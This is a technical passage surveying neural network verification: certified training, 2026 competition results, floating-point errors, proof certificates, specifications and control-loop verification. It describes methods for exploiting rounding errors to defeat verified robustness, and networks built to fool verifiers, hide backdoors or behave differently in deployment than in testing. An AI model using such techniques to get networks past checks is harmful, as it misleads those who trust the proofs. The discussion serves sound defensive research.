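Mixing the losses works only if the interval bounds stay reasonably small, but in a deep network they can become enormous. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) shows that the MTL-IBP loss then stays close to the adversarial loss if α is small and becomes extremely large if α is larger. Developers therefore use special starting weights and penalties to keep the bounds small.

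### Why looser bounds often train better

CROWN and zonotopes usually give tighter bounds than intervals, so they might seem better for training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They trained the same network on handwritten digits with five relaxations, and then used the same relaxation to prove robustness at a radius of 0.3:

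| Relaxation | Tightness on an ordinary network | Images proved robust after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for unstable neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A higher tightness score means the relaxation could prove more about an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals also did best, at 29.0%, compared with 20.0% to 24.3% for the three other relaxations that fit in memory.

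The problem must lie in how training searches for weights, because Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one give at least as many proofs as the best possible weights for the looser one. Gradient descent, the step-by-step search that trains the network, doesn't find those weights, and they identify two likely reasons.

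One problem is that some bounds jump as the network's parameters change. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, z = x + w, where w is a trainable parameter, and the output is 1 + h, where h = max(0, z). For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1. While w is 0 or less, CROWN uses the lower bound h ≥ 0 and gets exactly 1. Once w is above 0, it uses h ≥ z instead, and the bound on the output drops to almost 0. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so a small step can make the loss much worse.

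The other reason is sensitivity. The lines in CROWN and zonotopes have slopes, such as u/(u − l), that depend on the weights. Combining these fractions over many layers makes the final bound a very complicated function of the early weights, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. Interval bounds have neither problem.

This explanation fits all five relaxations, but five cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

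A later paper, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), tests the explanation more directly by averaging the loss over small random changes, which turns a sudden jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow. With this smoothing, tight relaxations became usable for training, as expected if the explanation is correct.

Interval training also changes the network so that its interval bounds are tighter, as it did when it reduced w in the small network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found in experiments that interval-based training makes these bounds much tighter, while other training methods do not. Intervals can therefore work well for verifying a network trained with them, even though they work poorly on an ordinary network.

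Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that interval training reaches zero robust training error with high probability on a two-layer ReLU network, if the network is very wide and the radius is small. Because of these conditions, the theorem doesn't cover the networks discussed below.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

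The 2026 verifier competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, for which Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues give the results for all 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, to show what it would be if the network were robust on every image that timed out:

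| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
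| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first row, the network classifies 17.5% of the images correctly, but the verifier does not prove it robust on them. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 of these percentage points. For the other 11 or so, the verifier found real adversarial examples. At 8/255, nearly all such images have real adversarial examples, so a better verifier would hardly help.

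The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one but a higher upper limit. It may be more robust, but the verifier timed out too often to tell.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The competition's benchmark consists of 60 of the queries, including 18 that timed out, so that developers can measure progress on hard cases. A shorter time limit may be enough for comparing training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the same settings still performed best. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

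Training for provable robustness also lowers standard accuracy. De Palma's adversarially trained networks, which have a similar seven-layer design, reached 88.23% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 78.16% at 8/255 and 47.18% on TinyImageNet. The normal networks in the table are about 5, 21 and 6 points lower. At 8/255, the normal network misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary photographs, so it would be of little practical use.

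### Better results, and where progress has stalled

Other work in 2026 has improved on some of these figures. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy and 39.75% standard accuracy, using MTL-IBP with settings found by automatic search.

Two other groups trained a certifiable "student" network to match an adversarially trained "teacher". De Palma's student matches the teacher's internal values, while Melis and colleagues' student matches the teacher's output probabilities, even on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's method raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Melis and colleagues reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, slightly below Kaulen's benchmark network, and 35.84% at 8/255, slightly above it.

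Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped for ReLU networks. With careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues got 35.35% from plain interval training, the oldest of these methods. SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, reaches 40.39%. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no allowed change can alter the prediction, so robustness can be proved without a search. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

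Small differences between published figures may not be meaningful. Researchers commonly choose settings using the test images, which favors settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

These methods are also still limited to fairly small images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method achieved an average standard accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12%.

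### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger models because it only runs the network and never has to bound its neurons. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), σ is 0.25, and the method uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to estimate p. If p is 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, it is only about 0.8. For a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.25 covers every change of up to 1/255 per value, but not every change of 2/255.

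Since p is an estimate, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong in this setup. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to run the network many times for each prediction. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the extra computation rules the method out for some applications.

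## Errors in verifiers, floating-point arithmetic and checkable proofs

A verifier may report a false property as proved because it has a bug or mishandles rounding during the proof. Even a correct proof can mislead people if the deployed software computes something different from the model the verifier checked.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Solvers such as Z3 are so large that it would be surprising if they had no bugs. Developers look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. To notice a wrong answer, they also need to know the right one. One trick is to build a new formula from two old ones. For example, x > 3 and y < 1 are both satisfiable. If z stands for x + y, we can replace x with z − y and join the two formulas:

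z − y > 3 ∧ y < 1

This formula must also be satisfiable, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a bug. In 2020 Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su used this idea to find dozens of bugs in Z3 and CVC4, most of which could make the solvers give wrong answers.

Neural network verifiers need the same kind of test, and one example is the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks are built from logical formulas. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 of its queries. The organizers rejected 14 answers from SuperSimple, the deliberately simple verifier.

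The SAT ReLU networks have an unusual structure and only one hidden layer, so they can't reveal every bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hides counterexamples in more varied networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. It trains each network to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and correct, robust answers at most others. Attacks such as projected gradient descent rarely find the chosen points, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples and revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

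The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of this benchmark for VNN-COMP. In 2025 every property in it was false, so a reported proof probably meant that the verifier had a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. The 2026 version seems to include some true properties, since five verifiers each got credit for 14 proofs. On this benchmark, the organizers rejected one answer from α,β-CROWN and eight from NeuralSAT.

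Over the whole regular track, Ladner and colleagues count 94 rejected answers for NeuralSAT and 1 for α,β-CROWN. The count includes reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, which may still be right, so a rejected answer is not necessarily a false proof. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, had the most rejected answers, 955. Its developer partly blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Such a bug is less dangerous than one that leads people to trust an unsafe network.

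### How rounding can produce a false proof

Most neural network verifiers reason about real numbers but calculate with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. As a result, the order of additions can change the answer:

```
(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1
```

The format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears.

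This can completely change a network's output. Take this network, with x between 0.5 and 1:

```
h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)
d = h − 16,777,216
score_A = 2.5
score_B = 3 − 3·d
```

With real numbers, d equals x, so B scores at most 1.5 and the network always outputs A. With 32-bit numbers, d is always 0, so B scores 3 and the network always outputs B. A verifier that calculated in 32 bits and ignored rounding could therefore "prove" that the network always outputs B, which is false for the real-number network and for software that uses 64-bit numbers.

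A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Here it would compute that h is between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so d is between 0 and 2, and B's score is between −3 and 3. It would then have to return "unknown", but it would not report a false proof. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they don't say the same for graphics processors, which it uses for large networks.

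Real networks don't usually contain numbers like 16,777,216, but smaller rounding errors can still invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this for MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They used classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and looked for proofs that only just succeed:

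1. Darken a test image until the verifier can barely prove robustness. Multiplying the brightness by a factor that is smaller by less than one ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find an image in the box where the correct class has almost the smallest possible lead.
3. Randomly change that image's pixels by up to 0.0000002, without leaving the box, until the network misclassifies it.

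The last step works because rounding errors can change the scores by more than the remaining lead. The researchers found such images for several ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Each way rounds differently, so they had to search separately for each one.

Since Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to make the proof as fragile as possible, their results don't show how often ordinary images are affected. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

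Users could require the correct class to win by a margin larger than any likely rounding error. This would help with ordinary networks, but a fixed margin is not enough if an attacker designs the network. In the example above, rounding changes B's score by up to 3. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents networks built to exploit rounding errors in this way, so that a complete verifier miscalculates their robustness. An attacker could use such a network to hide a backdoor, a special input that triggers harmful behavior. A company that accepts outsiders' networks if they pass verification would be especially vulnerable.

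### Checking counterexamples at the competition

Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the required conditions. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the problem, because a property can be true for the original input region but false for a slightly larger one. The organizers could then have to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property.

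Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the input conditions exactly. The organizers run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any verifier that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organizers don't use the counterexample to penalize other verifiers.

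For example, in the small network from earlier sections, A always scores 2.5 and B's highest score is 2ε. If ε is 1.24999, B can score at most 2.49998, so the network is robust. A rounding error might still lead a verifier to return the input (1.24999, 0) as a counterexample. B's score there is only 0.00002 below A's, so this verifier and one that proved robustness would both get full points.

This rule prevents the worst contradictions and makes the results reproducible. But ONNX Runtime also uses floating-point numbers, so it can't show what the real-number network would do. Another program might give a different answer in a very close case.

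### When the deployed software differs from the model

A verifier with perfect arithmetic would correctly prove that the network with 16,777,216 always outputs A, but 32-bit software running the same network would always output B. A malicious developer could exploit such differences in arithmetic by making a network that behaves well on the computer used for testing and badly on the one used in practice.

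Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, list many reasons deployed software can differ from the verified model. An ONNX file does not specify the order of every addition, and computers often add numbers in parallel, which can change the order from one run to the next. Software may also choose between several convolution algorithms or merge layers to save time. The conversion to ONNX can introduce errors because it is largely manual and unverified.

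Using integers instead of floating-point numbers avoids some of these problems. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. But common verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou are designed for real numbers, so most methods for integer networks use bit-vectors or integer programming.

Another option is to translate the network into a program and verify it with a tool such as CBMC, which models floating-point operations at the bit level. Manino and colleagues used NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 tasks in C, to test how well this works. The tasks range from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and slightly more than half of the properties are false.

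Some of the properties are true for real numbers but false for the code. SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), should never decrease as x increases. But with 32-bit floating-point numbers, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.9374999 for x = 15.0000029. For functions with a single input, the researchers could determine whether a property holds by trying every 32-bit number.

They tested eight software verifiers, using the settings that the developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition and a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per task:

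| Verifier | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a verifier solved 11% of the tasks and gave wrong answers on 3%, most of them false alarms. PeSCo's ten false proofs were all about networks built from logical formulas, like those in SAT ReLU.

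### Why software verifiers struggle with neural networks

One reason is size. On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the single-layer tasks, but only 3% of those about networks for controlling vehicles and similar systems. Only CBMC solved any of the control tasks. ESBMC solved all 12 tasks based on formulas with five variables, four of the 12 with eight variables, and none with more. Specialized neural network verifiers can handle similar networks with up to 100 variables, but they treat the values as real numbers. They also use bounds for whole layers, while a software verifier has to reason about the rounding of every multiplication and addition.

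Mathematical functions such as exp and tanh cause further trouble because C does not specify exactly how to round their results. 2LS gives up when it finds such a function. CBMC often lets the function return any number, or any number in a reasonable range, so it may report a violation that the real function could never cause.

Manino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the functions' code from MUSL, an open-source C library. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct answers. But PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer returned "unknown" on every task with the added code, even tasks that didn't use the functions.

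The tests have also helped developers find bugs. The 2023 version of ESBMC gives 210 false proofs and 85 false alarms on these tasks. Its developers traced a sharp rise in false proofs to a k-induction bug they had not noticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. The 2024 version gives no wrong answers. All the researchers behind the benchmark also work on ESBMC, so they tested it without changing it for this study.

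NeuroCodeBench 2.0 became part of the software verification competition in 2026. Some verifiers have improved since, but the effect was smaller than after the first version. ESBMC went from ten false proofs in 2025 to no wrong answers in 2026, but the number of tasks it solved fell from 231 to 114.

### Proof certificates

Developers can have a verifier record its reasoning for a much smaller program to check, instead of trying to remove every bug from the verifier. If the verifier reports that a property is violated, the counterexample is enough to check the result. For properties reported to hold, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates that follow the verifier's division into cases. For each case at the end of a branch, the certificate gives Farkas multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

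Take the small network again, where A scores 2.5 and B scores h1 + h2. The neurons' inputs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and both x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1. To show that B never scores 2.5 or more, a certificate could use the same three cases as the branch-and-bound proof:

| Case | A violation requires | The certificate uses | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | h2 ≥ 2.5 | h2 ≤ 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
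| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, each multiplied by 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| Both active | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≤ 1, multiplied by 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, then does the multiplication and addition. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers.

The bound h2 ≤ 2 also needs a proof. It follows from x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, because the second neuron's input is then at most 2. As *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains, the certificate stores such a bound as a lemma, with its own multipliers, so that the checker can verify it too.

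A verifier can also reuse the result of a case that leads to a contradiction. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), each certificate lists the neuron states it assumes. The middle row of the table then proves a learned clause that, in any violation, the first neuron is inactive or the second is active. Since the clause comes with its own proof, a checker can confirm it before the verifier uses it elsewhere.

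Small rounding errors in the multipliers are usually harmless. If the verifier gave 1.999 instead of 2 in the last row, the sum would contain an extra 0.001·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, this adds at most 0.001, much less than the gap of 0.5 between 2.5 and 2. The verifier can therefore search for multipliers with fast floating-point arithmetic and leave the exact calculation to the checker.

If a rounding error invalidates a case, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The user can then give that case to an SMT solver that produces proofs and insert the resulting proof into the certificate.

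### The cost of checking

The number of cases largely determines a certificate's size. With one multiplier per neuron in each case, a proof for a 300-neuron network with a million cases could need 300 million multipliers, or 2.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A counterexample for the same network is just a few input values. A verifier may derive many bounds that the final proof doesn't need, so *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shorten certificates.

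The 2022 certificates added little to Marabou's running time in tests on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. Checking is also much simpler than verification and requires no division, which makes the calculation more stable. However, Cordeiro and colleagues note that the checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could still make a rounding error.

Researchers have since written a separate checker in Imandra, a programming language in which people can also prove programs correct. The checker calculates exactly but is slower. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes how they proved the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. They first proved a general version about sums of linear expressions, which is easier to handle in a proof assistant, and then derived the version for networks. A program converts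 Marabou's certificates into the form this version requires.

Few verifiers offered certificates when Cordeiro and colleagues compared tools in 2025. Marabou did, but α,β-CROWN did not. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP is to require a certificate for every proof.

### Certificates from SAT and SMT solvers

SAT solvers have a common certificate format, DRAT, which mainly lists the clauses the solver learned. To check a clause, the checker assumes it is false and uses unit propagation to look for a conflict.

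SMT solvers have no single standard proof format, and they need more complicated formats because their proofs also involve arithmetic, functions and quantifiers. cvc5 and the solver veriT can produce proofs in the Alethe format, which names the rule behind each step and includes the Farkas multipliers for linear arithmetic. Z3 has its own format, in which some steps state a result without fully explaining it, so the checker has to work out the details. Detailed proofs take more space but allow a simpler checker.

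### What a certificate can't guarantee

A checker that is correct and calculates exactly won't accept a false proof, even if the verifier has a bug or makes a rounding error. But the checker also needs the right constraints. If the same faulty program translates the network into constraints for both the verifier and the checker, the certificate may prove a property of the wrong network.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the deployed software matches the model. The network with 16,777,216 could have a valid certificate showing that it always outputs A, while the 32-bit software always outputs B.

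## Properties beyond small pixel changes

Even when a proof is correct and covers the right software, its usefulness depends on the property it establishes. Most of the image proofs described so far cover a box of radius ε around a test image, which is easy to write down but matches real changes poorly. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, some pixels at the edges of its strokes go from 0 to 1. The moved digit is therefore outside every box around the original image with a radius below 1, although a person would hardly notice the difference. A box of radius 0.1 also contains huge numbers of noise patterns that no camera would produce.

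The boxes also surround only the inputs someone chose to check. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but that usually nobody can define this set mathematically. Researchers approximate it with small regions around known examples. A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these regions, so it gets no guarantee.

Certified accuracy does apply to new images, but only as a statistic. One CIFAR-10 network in the section on training had a certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images, and the figure for new images from the same source should be within about one percentage point of that. Finding out whether a particular new image is among the 66% requires running the verifier on it, which can take many minutes.

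Local robustness is still worth proving because it is necessary for correct classification. If ε is too small a change for people to see, all the images in the box show the same thing, so a network that classifies two of them differently must be wrong about at least one. Researchers can check for this inconsistency without defining what a cat looks like.

The sides of a box don't have to be pixel values. Developers can put a second network in front of the classifier to turn a few meaningful numbers into an image. They can also add layers after a network to compute the quantity they want to limit. In a power-grid benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the main network predicts how to run the grid, and the added layers calculate how badly the prediction breaks physical limits, such as the maximum power on a line. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the benchmark's 69 properties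 and found counterexamples to 6.

### Slanted digits, road scenes and moving cameras

The distribution-shift benchmark puts a generator in front of a classifier for handwritten digits. The generator takes a digit and eight numbers that describe how to slant it, and produces the slanted image. The box limits only those eight numbers, and the property is that the classifier classifies every resulting image correctly. Six verifiers settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

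These proofs cover changes that a pixel box of any useful size would miss, but they cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce some kinds of slant, the proofs don't apply to them.

Another benchmark uses a neural network that generates images of road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the chosen distance. The best verifiers found counterexamples for 12 of the 21 queries and proofs for 8. Since both networks learned from data, a counterexample may mean that the second network gave a wrong estimate for an accurate image or that the generator produced an inaccurate image.

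MetaRoom, the benchmark with a moving camera, uses pixel ranges instead of a generator. Its designers calculated how each pixel changes as the camera moves along a short path, then gave each pixel its own range. The camera can move in only one way, but the 5,376 ranges vary independently, so they allow every real view along the path and many images that no camera position would give. A proof therefore covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an impossible image. The best verifiers found proofs for 93 of 100 queries and counterexamples for 6.

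This also suggests why the movements in MetaRoom are so small. Once an edge in the scene moves by a whole pixel, the pixels along it need very wide ranges, and the box fills with images that no movement could produce.

### Boxes around sentences

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Changing one letter can leave the meaning intact or reverse it. The safeNLP benchmark gets around this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent sentences. Its designers built each specification in four steps:

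1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognize, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, or a medical question.
2. Generate variations by changing letters and words, and have a language model called Vicuna rewrite the sentence.
3. Convert every version into 30 numbers with an existing model, Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the versions.

The property holds if the classifier recognizes every point in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

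Such a box probably contains more than paraphrases. A box with 30 sides has more than a billion corners, far more than the number of sentences used to build it. Each corner combines extreme values from many versions, so it may match no sentence, or one with a different meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap. In their simplest example, a program stores a yes/no answer as 1 or 0. A verifier that allows everything in between also has to consider meaningless values such as 0.97.

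So the 662 counterexamples don't show that 662 sentences have a rewording that fools the classifier. The proofs are easier to interpret, since each one covers all the variations used to build its box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof covers the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT. A useful check would be to embed sentences from the opposite class and see whether any land in the box. If one does, a classifier that labels that sentence correctly must fail the property.

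### Comparing two runs

Some properties compare a network's outputs on two different inputs. For example, a network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. In the small network from earlier sections, B's score is max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), and it should never fall when x1 rises.

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format describes one run of one network, so users had to merge two copies into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. It also means that the verified file is not the one in use. In version 2.0, the main part of the query would be:

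```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input X float32 [2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
    (declare-input V float32 [2])
    (declare-output W float32 [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[1] W[1]))
```

As before, the file describes a counterexample. The two runs have the same x2, and the second has an equal or higher x1 but a lower score for B.

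If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, B's score in each run is between 0 and 2, so bounding the runs separately can't rule out a drop. But if x1 rises by d, the inputs of both ReLUs also rise by d, and a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. A verifier that tracks the difference between the runs can prove the property without any splits. For the new queries, PyRAT's developers used zonotopes that track such relations.

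Verifiers can already prove some properties of this kind. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries in the benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, which includes monotonicity properties. On another benchmark, which tests whether the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 queries. The organizers had no description of that benchmark, so it is unclear whether the networks were supposed to be monotonic in this way.

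Comparing runs could also remove the dependence on test images. Global robustness requires every two nearby inputs to get the same answer. No classifier that uses more than one class can fully meet this requirement, because inputs on either side of the boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily close. Confidence-based robustness is a more realistic version that allows the answer to change only near that boundary. Katz and colleagues could verify global properties only for small networks, and researchers are still developing methods to verify such properties, such as the one in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

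VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets users specify a number type, such as float32, so they can make clear whether rounding matters in a query. The meaning of the network is harder to specify, because ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Roy and colleagues therefore listed what a network format has to supply, including its number types and the function that each network computes. They defined the rest of the language relative to that list and checked the definitions in Agda, a proof assistant. A working group formed in 2024 to write the missing definitions for part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date.

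### Networks inside a control loop

A controller repeatedly measures the state of a system, such as its position and speed, and a network chooses a command. The system moves between measurements, so a proof about a single decision doesn't show where a series of them will lead.

To cover the whole series, a verifier calculates reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at each moment. It starts with the possible initial states, bounds the network's commands, uses the equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeats. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analyzed.

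Verifying a controller over many steps is difficult because errors in the calculated ranges build up. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller adds −x/2 to it. The real range halves every time. A verifier that stores only ranges will calculate that the command is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new x is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the real range is about ±0.001 and the calculated one is about ±58. Better tools keep expressions that link the command to the state, but with a real network these expressions are only approximate.

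Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control tasks. These are the results of three of the tools on some of the tasks, with the time each proof took:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
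| The same, training on sets of states | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Bring a small drone to a set height and hold it there | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Balance a pole on a cart | only from a smaller range of starting states | not proved | – |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | not proved | – | not proved |

As with image classifiers, training made a large difference to how hard verification was. Both robot controllers are the same size, but the one trained on whole sets of states was much easier to verify.

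The spacecraft's speed limit is nonlinear because it depends on the distance to the target. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable, but its reachable sets grew too large to be useful. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof about ten seconds of motion must cover 500 control steps.

All the networks in this competition have fewer than about a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs. The set of solved tasks has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

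The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a single-pendulum task, it found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved. Both results can be right because the two models of the loop describe different systems.

The specification can also be flawed. In the VerticalCAS task, a relative of ACAS Xu, an aircraft is descending toward another about 130 feet below it. Nine networks advise the pilot, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. With a typical pilot response, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the aircraft keep this separation for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. According to the task's equations, no advice could have prevented those violations. If the descending aircraft starts 129 feet above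 the other at 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest permitted climb leaves a gap of 99.5 feet after two seconds. The two aircraft are then still more than 20 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the violation isn't a near-collision.

### Safety certificates

Reachable sets cover a fixed period, just as unrolling a loop covers a fixed number of passes. To prove that a system stays safe for ever, developers can use the equivalent of a loop invariant. They train another network, called a neural safety certificate, to mark a set of states as safe. The verifier then checks two conditions:

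- Every marked state meets the safety requirements.
- From every marked state, the controller's next step leads to another marked state.

If both hold and the system starts in a marked state, it can never become unsafe. The verifier has to check only one step, so errors don't build up over time, but it has to check that step for every state in the region.

The competition for neural network verifiers included 12 such queries, for systems with two to six state variables. The leading tools proved 6 and found counterexamples to the other 6. The property to be proved for the drone controller with 275 parameters is similar. It requires a measure of the drone's distance from stability to behave as stability requires throughout a region. α,β-CROWN proved this in 68 of 80 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12.

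All these proofs depend on the equations for the physical system. For the drone, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network that approximates them. The drone proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and a real drone may behave differently.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. For each word, or each patch of an image, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

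In a ReLU network, the verifier multiplies variables only by fixed weights. In attention it also has to multiply variables by each other, once for the scores and again for the weighted sum. If x and y are between −1 and 1, two linear lower bounds on their product are

```
x·y ≥ x + y − 1
x·y ≥ −x − y − 1
```

When x and y are both 0, these bounds give −1, but the real product is 0. Splitting the range helps, but a product never becomes exactly linear, as a ReLU does. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose linear bounds with adjustable parameters for these products to make the results more precise.

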